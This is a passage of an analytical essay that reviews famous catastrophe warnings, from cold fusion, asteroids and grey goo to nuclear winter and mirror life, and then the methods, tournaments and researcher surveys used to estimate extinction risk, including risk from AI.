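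By March 2019 Price had given up on Rossi, whose American backer had refused to pay him an $89 million fee. Price conceded that there was evidence of dishonesty, but he still thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had what it claimed. A few months later, the three physicists who judged the bets decided in favour of his opponents.

Google had meanwhile spent $10 million on a much better test, carried out by researchers at several universities and laboratories. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, reported no evidence of cold fusion. They did not completely rule it out, because nobody had created the conditions that believers said were necessary inside the metal.

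Research has continued. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reported that an American government agency was giving $10 million to eight projects. In August 2025 a team led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had worked on the Google project, raised the rate of fusion in a small particle accelerator by 15 per cent. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) explains that they used electricity to squeeze more fuel into a palladium target. This does not rescue the 1989 claim. Ball points out that fusion was already happening in the accelerator through high-energy collisions, and that the machine uses more than 10 trillion times as much energy as the fusion releases. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) also described the work as unlikely to lead to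 a new source of energy.

Losing the bets did not change Price's mind. In 2022 he still thought the critics had been reckless, and he asked scientists to stop using words like "crank" and "debunk" as insults. He had also become more confident, giving at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company developing boilers. He reasoned that either the claims were true, the company had made a gross error, or somebody was lying, and he found the last two unlikely. But his evidence was the company's own progress chart, which would look much the same if the company had fooled itself.

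Price was right that somebody should investigate cold fusion. If a new source of clean energy would be worth $1 trillion, Google's $10 million was a reasonable gamble even with a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. A person could therefore think cold fusion almost certainly imaginary and still approve of the search. The failure doesn't count against Price either, because anyone who backs 5 per cent chances should expect to lose 19 times out of 20.

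The same calculation would support a great many fringe ideas, because supporters who were allowed to estimate both numbers could claim a 1 in 100,000 chance of being worth $1 trillion. Price's 5 per cent threshold would exclude most of these ideas, but he did not derive it from any calculation, and he applied it leniently. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 experts to review the evidence for cold fusion, and one found it completely convincing. Price remarked that this was more than 5 per cent of them, but the share of a panel that believes a claim is not the probability that the claim is true.

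His rule for when to start investigating an idea also didn't cover when to stop. His confidence had gone up even though two companies had failed to convince the judges and a well-funded search had found nothing. Cold fusion therefore supports giving a scorned idea one competent test when a lot is at stake, but it gives little reason to believe the idea afterwards. The trap was also less severe than he had feared. Google, the European Union and the US government all paid for research, and *Nature*, a journal he partly blamed for the trap, published the Google team's results.

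### Asteroids

Astronomers who worried about asteroids fared better. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported that clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, so they concluded that a huge asteroid had hit the Earth. Other scientists began to suggest searching for the next one, but officials and reporters found the idea funny, a reaction the scientists called the "giggle factor". It can't have helped that a NASA working group called the search it proposed in 1992 Spaceguard, a name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

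In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter while astronomers worldwide watched. Some left dark marks as wide as the Earth. The collisions hardly changed scientists' estimates of the odds of an impact on Earth, which were already based on craters and asteroid counts, but they made the danger much harder to ridicule. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and it met the goal a little late.

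No large asteroid that astronomers have found is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. The astronomers' warning was still correct, because they had said that large impacts happen and that almost nobody was watching for them, and had not predicted an impact on any particular date. The search then showed that the danger in the near future was smaller than anyone could have known beforehand, which counts as a success by the standard Price set for CSER.

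Even here, agreeing to study the danger did not settle what to do about it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They thought this might be the greater danger for now.

Asteroids are a very favourable case for people who want to take odd warnings seriously. Past impacts left evidence in the rocks, and anyone with a telescope could check the rest. There is no comparable physical evidence of danger from a machine that nobody has built.

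### Grey goo

Self-replicating nanomachines are a better comparison for that reason. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He wrote that if they could live on ordinary matter and outcompete bacteria, they might turn the living world to dust in days, which he called the "gray goo problem". The idea spread after 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired*. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed ways humanity might suddenly go extinct in rough order of probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first.

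Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on carbon molecules, replied that Drexler's machines could not work because the "fingers" they would need to move single atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in 2003. It ended with Smalley accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

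In a 2004 report on nanotechnology for the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering saw no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned that loose nanoparticles might be toxic to people and wildlife.

Drexler retreated in the same year. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that nanotechnology would work better in something like a small factory and did not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Somebody might still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but was very unlikely to build one by accident. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

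Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built one of these machines. The existential-risk field can't blame this false alarm on outsiders, because Bostrom ranked the danger highly and CSER still listed nanotechnology among its subjects in 2012. In the field's defence, examining the idea took few resources, and Drexler himself did much of the work of scaling it back. But his warning had sounded as though he knew exactly how the catastrophe would unfold, and a detailed mechanism makes a danger easier to check without making it likely.

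### Nuclear winter

Some warnings cannot be judged right or wrong. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. They calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight for months, and that temperatures inland might fall to between −15 and −25°C. In a companion paper, a group of biologists wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. Sagan had described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, several weeks earlier, and some colleagues thought he was campaigning.

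The most damaging criticism was that the 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, which left out the warmth of the oceans and the winds that would spread the smoke unevenly. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider ran a more realistic model and got a much milder result, which became known as "nuclear autumn". They considered the apocalyptic outcome extremely unlikely but still expected serious damage to harvests. Sagan's standing suffered again in 1991, after he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough, and the effects stayed regional.

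Since 2007 Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and others have revisited the question with modern climate models and found that smoke reaching the upper atmosphere would stay there for years, longer than the early models suggested. Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos simulated a burning city and found that far less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Much of the disagreement is now about how much of a city would burn and how fiercely, which nobody can test directly.

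After 43 years, extinction looks much less likely than it did to the biologists of 1983, but famine on an unprecedented scale is still a serious possibility, so the warning can't be judged simply right or wrong.

### Two warnings that people believed

If ridicule often hides real dangers, it matters how well people respond to warnings they take seriously. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off when colleagues objected, and in 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain kinds of experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for the experiments that seemed more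 dangerous.

No epidemic followed, either because the precautions worked or because there was little to guard against. In the late 1970s researchers deliberately put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The American authorities then relaxed the rules step by step. Laboratories have since done enormous numbers of these experiments, and since 1982 diabetics have injected insulin made by altered bacteria. Nothing terrible happened, so most of the danger that Berg's colleagues feared was probably never there. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. The episode delayed some research by a year or two, but finding out was worth that delay.

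Paul Ehrlich's false alarm was much worse. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for studying butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The public took him seriously. The book sold about two million copies, and he became a regular guest on American television. Famines killed millions of people in that decade, but far fewer than he had predicted, and new varieties of wheat and rice helped farmers feed a population that has since more than doubled. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

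People sometimes defend a failed forecast by saying that the warning spurred others to prevent the disaster. Ehrlich cannot use this defence, because he wrote that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

Fear of overpopulation also helped to justify the Indian government's campaign of 1975 to 1977, in which officials sterilised millions of people, many under duress. The fear was widespread before Ehrlich wrote, so he doesn't bear all the blame. Price's assumption that a false positive wastes only a little time and money would have been badly wrong here. Ehrlich's fame also shows that a distinguished scientist can persuade people of a mistaken view on a subject slightly outside his field.

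### Mirror life

The most recent case is a warning about mirror bacteria, which came in part from some of the people best placed to ridicule it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules in the opposite form.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why making one might be disastrous. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria evolved to recognise natural bacteria, so they might fail to stop a mirror one. Most antibiotics would not work on it either. Doctors might eventually develop new drugs for people, but there would probably be no way to protect every vulnerable crop and wild species.

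Scientists first warned against making mirror organisms in 1992, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. For decades nobody assessed the danger thoroughly, and the European Union, the United States and China all funded projects working towards mirror life, some as recently as 2019. That year Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded MIRI and FHI, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including this one. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the idea to someone in the foundation's biosecurity group.

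In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the group included two Nobel laureates and several scientists who had held a $3 million grant to build mirror cells. Some of the group said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they were passionate defenders of free research and did not call for bans lightly.

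This is far better evidence than the prestige CSER got from Cambridge. These scientists knew the relevant biology, and some were giving up their own ambitions, so they had strong reason to keep quiet if the argument looked weak.

By late 2026 their view had become close to official. A brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, which UNU's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* summarises, rates the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from mirror life that can reproduce as extraordinarily high. Ireland knew of no group still trying to make mirror life. Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that scientists cannot yet build even an ordinary cell from non-living parts, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November, estimates that mirror life is ten to 30 years away.

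The debate is now about where research should stop. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, partly because they last longer in the body, so few people want to ban them all. Some scientists would draw the line at making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva foundation, also favoured a few narrow limits over sweeping rules. The alarm does not extend to artificial cells in general. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) concluded that these do not usually bring fundamentally new kinds of risk.

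Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the warning about mirror bacteria. He told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. His doubt is reasonable, because most of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists who raised the alarm think it could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Researchers can test parts of this dispute without making a mirror cell. For instance, they already know that mirror proteins tend to provoke a weaker immune response than ordinary ones, as expected if the warning is right.

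It is too early to say whether the warning about mirror life was right, and if everyone heeds it, nobody may ever find out. The warning was also unusually easy to heed, which may partly explain the ready agreement in 2024. The World Health Organization sees few benefits in mirror life that chemists could not get in other ways, and no industry depends on it.

### Does doomsaying have a bad record?

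Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that prophets of doom have been wrong so often that people should be wary of the next one. He named FHI, CSER and FLI among the institutes that rich technologists had funded to look for new threats. He also thought false alarms could themselves be disastrous. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist fed the nuclear arms race, and fear of weapons that Iraq did not have helped to justify the 2003 invasion. People who hear that the world may end in a dozen ways may also decide that nothing they do will matter.

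The record could not include a correct warning of extinction, because nobody would have survived to add it. That holds equally for a cult leader's predictions of the end of the world, so it gives no reason to believe any particular warning. Nor does it apply to smaller disasters, which leave survivors to record them. If technology often came close to killing everyone, it should quite often have killed millions by accident.

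A few cases hint that some have. Many virologists think the influenza that spread round the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was almost identical to a strain that had vanished in the 1950s. Rees predicted in the early 2000s that an act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020, and Pinker bet him $400 that it would not. Covid-19 then killed millions of people. Who should win the bet depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which investigators have not settled.

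The other common reply is that a successful warning looks like a false one, because people act on it and the disaster never comes. Sometimes this is right. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers scoffed. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed to cut production of the gases, so the damage was visible before the remedy. Pinker's example, the millennium bug, is more doubtful. Programmers did fix real faults before 2000, but countries that spent much less on repairs also had little trouble, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Anyone who claims that a warning worked should have evidence of this sort.

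These cases cannot show what share of such warnings come true. None of the catastrophes feared in the six warnings about asteroids, grey goo, nuclear winter, recombinant DNA, population and mirror life has happened. But if each warning had an independent chance *q* of coming true, the chance of six misses would be (1 − *q*)⁶, which is still 5 per cent when *q* is 39 per cent, so six misses rule out very little. It would take about 3,000 independent misses to lower that upper limit on *q* from 39 per cent to 1 in 1,000, a level at which research can still be worth funding. Several of the warnings have also had no real chance to come true, because nobody has fought a large nuclear war or built a mirror cell.

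A more lenient test is whether each warning's basic mechanism held up under scrutiny. It did for asteroids, has so far for mirror life, and partly did for nuclear winter. It failed, or at least looks much weaker, for the other three. Three out of six is compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 88 per cent, and even that range assumes a random sample, whereas these cases were included because they are famous.

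Pinker's argument is therefore strongest against people who are sure of disaster, as Ehrlich was. Anyone who sounds as sure today needs much better evidence than he had. The argument is weaker against a request for research, because even a long run of failed predictions is consistent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

How likely a new warning seems to be right also depends a good deal on what people compare it with. It seems very unlikely if they compare it with religious prophecies and bestsellers about the end of civilisation, but much more likely if they compare it with dangers that specialists described in detail and other specialists then checked. Ridicule does little to show which comparison fits, since people laughed at the asteroid hunters but invited Ehrlich, who had written one of the bestsellers, onto television.

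## Can anyone put a number on an unprecedented catastrophe?

Six famous warnings are too few to show how often such warnings come true, so anyone who wants the probability of a new catastrophe has to estimate it some other way. Bostrom and Price both offered figures, but only as personal opinions. Physicists have produced much better estimates for a few dangers, and their success helps explain why nobody has done the same for AI.

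### Where the numbers come from

In 2020 Simon Beard of CSER, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods researchers used to estimate existential risks. They found no best method, but complained that people in the field kept repeating figures from poor applications of a method when better ones existed. Seth Baum, who runs a small American think tank on global catastrophes, replied in the same journal that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results. The main methods are physical models, historical base rates, expert elicitation and forecasting tournaments.

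A physical model starts from known laws. Astronomers can predict where an asteroid will be in 50 years because they understand gravity and can measure the orbit. Physical models are less reliable when an important quantity is unknown, such as how much smoke a nuclear war would produce in models of nuclear winter. There are no comparable laws for what a government will do in a crisis, or what a superintelligence would want.

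Base rates, or how often something has happened before, work well for natural hazards, but for a new technology researchers have to extrapolate from smaller disasters. Baum pointed out that they need two separate estimates, the chance of the event and the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Someone could estimate the chance of a nuclear war from the number of close calls since 1945, but there is no similar record for estimating whether the survivors would rebuild.

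Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting experts' judgements when data are scarce. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer questions separately, see how the others answered, and can then revise their own answers. Researchers in Australia and the United States recently used this method with 272 AI experts. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave five of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if people took practical precautions over the next five years.

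MIT Sloan described these risks as far above the levels society normally tolerates. But an aviation engineer's estimate draws on millions of flights and tests of each part, whereas these experts had only their own judgement. The study's "catastrophic" outcomes also include many that fall short of extinction.

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask people for probabilities and later score them against what happened. This shows who forecasts well, but only on questions whose answers are known soon enough to score.

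### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat from that fusion might cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test.

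A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore compared the energy nitrogen fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse under these conditions, so they deliberately assumed a very high rate. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest above 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could get anywhere near that hot. The physicists still wanted more work on the problem because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

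This method suits unprecedented events well because the physicists did not need a record of other planets catching fire, and anyone who doubted their answer could check each assumption.

The bomb project's scientists did not produce a probability of catastrophe, but a limit attributed to one of them later became famous. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Probably no one ever calculated a chance to compare with the limit, and the physicist Hans Bethe later insisted that there had never been any danger.

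*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were wrong by a factor of roughly two to four, which is more than the narrowest margin in the ignition report. That margin applied only at temperatures no bomb could reach, so the atmosphere was never that close to burning. But the same laboratory had made a serious mistake on a similar subject, despite having every reason to be careful.

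### When the safety argument might be wrong

The problem arose again with particle colliders. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. They later feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might make a black hole that would swallow the planet.

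The usual reply is that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. Physicists used this argument to put the chance of a disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

Ord and colleagues, who worked at or with FHI, thought the physicists' estimate was so small that it deserved suspicion. The argument behind it had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

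A safety report can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first half covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second half covers the case where it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The second half is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The table shows how much the answer depends on the two new numbers.

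| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Irrelevant | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

The first of these numbers is fairly easy to estimate. A statistical study of medical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The RHIC argument was also flawed. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument had not allowed for the possibility that the Earth had survived only by luck.

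The probability of a disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the RHIC argument, the upper limit on the risk fell to less than 1 in a trillion per year. Someone who thinks colliders are almost certainly harmless will choose a number nearer the one in the table's last row, and then the possibility of a flaw hardly matters.

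Physicists gave several arguments that the LHC was safe, so that one could still hold if another failed. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black hole it made should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should still carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar charged black holes, which the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth has survived. If the black holes had no charge, very dense stars would still have caught those made by cosmic rays. The dangerous kinds would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still observe them.

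The paper by Giddings and Mangano gave no odds. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an FHI conference. That figure may be right if the physics is, but nobody can be that sure of the physics.

Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case incomplete. If people would accept 1,000 deaths on average in return for the collider's discoveries, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a chance without a further argument. A physicist could reasonably offer one, since the LHC can only make black holes if gravity behaves in ways nobody has observed.

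The same formula lowers the estimates of people who are nearly certain of disaster. Suppose an argument implies a 99 per cent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent chance of extinction if it is, the overall probability falls to about 71 per cent. If the chance of a flaw is 90 per cent, it falls to about 14 per cent. Arguments about superintelligence are much less secure than particle physics, so the result depends heavily on what a person would believe without them.

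### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out what careful forecasters believe about extinction. The participants were 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general, and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world events over the following year or so.

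Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them with people from their own group, joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally read the arguments of other teams. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for good forecasts. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. These were the median forecasts:

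| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

Months of discussion did very little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. Individuals differed much more than the group medians did. Forecasts of extinction by AI ranged from one in a million or less to 37 per cent, excluding the most extreme 5 per cent at each end.

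Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain much of the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a more detailed breakdown. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI was 3 per cent, and the nuclear and biological experts' was 2 per cent, although they had no special knowledge of AI. People who choose to work on catastrophes may take them more seriously than others do, perhaps because they have studied the dangers more closely, or because people who already feared the worst were more likely to enter the field.

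Nobody had ever scored superforecasters on events 78 years away or on human extinction. Someone who forecasts elections well may do so by assuming that things will mostly stay as they are, and that assumption would fail badly with an unprecedented technology.

The institute later ran a smaller exercise to find the source of the disagreement. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The sceptics expected much slower change than the worried group did, though they did not deny that AI might eventually cause terrible harm.

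In September 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. An AI reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters had also been less accurate than the experts on three standard tests of AI ability.

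That counts somewhat in the experts' favour, but the misses on AI are not independent, since anyone who expected slow progress would get all those questions wrong. Across all the questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The people who did best on the short-range questions were about as worried about extinction as the rest. The check therefore could not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

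The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Asked when AI would outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. If the groups in the 2022 tournament would now agree this closely about timing, any remaining disagreement between them about extinction must come from their views on what such an AI would do.

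### Asking the people who build AI

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people than tournaments do, but each person spends much less time on the question. Grace and colleagues ran the best-known series. In their October 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal responded, about 15 per cent of those invited. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The mean was 9 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

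So few people replied that those who did might not be typical. Of the respondents, 58 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who did not reply would have given a lower chance, the true share would be only about 9 per cent, though that extreme is very unlikely. The organisers kept the invitation vague so that views on extinction would not affect who took part, and they found that most types of researcher replied at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader defends its methods against alleged misconceptions.

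Other surveys had response rates from 5 to 20 per cent. In 2019, 524 of 2,652 AI researchers answered a similar question about extremely bad outcomes, and their median answer was 2 per cent. In 2022, 327 of 6,323 specialists in computational linguistics answered a different survey, and 36 per cent of them thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

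Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimates people give. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes.

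The contradiction is smaller than it looks. On the broader question, 47 per cent of researchers gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent on the narrower one. Because people tend to give round numbers, this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median answer from 5 to 10 per cent.

Questions about dates show a much larger effect. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation* the date was 2116, almost 70 years later, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The order of the question also mattered. The 50 per cent point for tasks was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a date, but 34 years away when they named a date and asked for the probability.

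Reports can also misstate forecasters' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its panel what share of the panel would eventually pick each of three scenarios, and an early report treated their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The institute had to correct the report, because someone who expects 20 per cent of a panel to say that progress was rapid does not necessarily see a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress.

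Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a more basic complaint, that even asking about extinction promotes the idea. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few of them mentioned an existential threat. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9 per cent thought the reverse.

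The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. People answer an open question with whatever is on their minds, while a direct question makes them choose a number. Neither kind of answer shows how likely extinction is, and O'Donovan's team did not claim that the answers it collected predicted anything.

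More recent surveys have not solved the problem. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35 per cent of the researchers in Grace's survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions differed, and neither result gives a probability of catastrophe.

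*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put one of Grace's questions to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, including a great deal about these surveys, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

Who is asked matters more than any of this. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100. That is five times the usual answer from AI researchers and about 65 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction by AI, though the superforecasters' figure was for a narrower outcome. Figures from individual researchers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists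 one for the next decade, one with no time limit and one that assumes no regulation.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use similar past cases, as insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

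They also argued that nobody can tell who is good at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one person thinks a type of disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each time it could occur, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent. If 100 independent opportunities pass safely, that outcome is only about two and a half times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Humanity cannot run 100 such trials with its own extinction, so a person could be wrong by a factor of ten and still have an excellent record.

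They concluded that when a state restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's guess does not qualify. They preferred policies that would make sense whether the risk was high or low.

Some people who are very worried about AI also distrust these figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that people in Silicon Valley trade their estimates "like baseball cards". Inside an AI company, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

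Price had already answered part of this argument in 2023. The engineers who warned NASA about the *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Decision-makers often have only rough judgements from experts, and they must use them because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that refuses to estimate the risk from AI and lets companies carry on is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

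Price is right that nobody can avoid the decision, but that does not make any particular number reliable. The *Challenger* engineers also had better evidence than today's AI forecasters. They had seen damage to the seals after earlier launches, including a cold one, and could explain why cold would make it worse. Their warning would have deserved attention even without a percentage.

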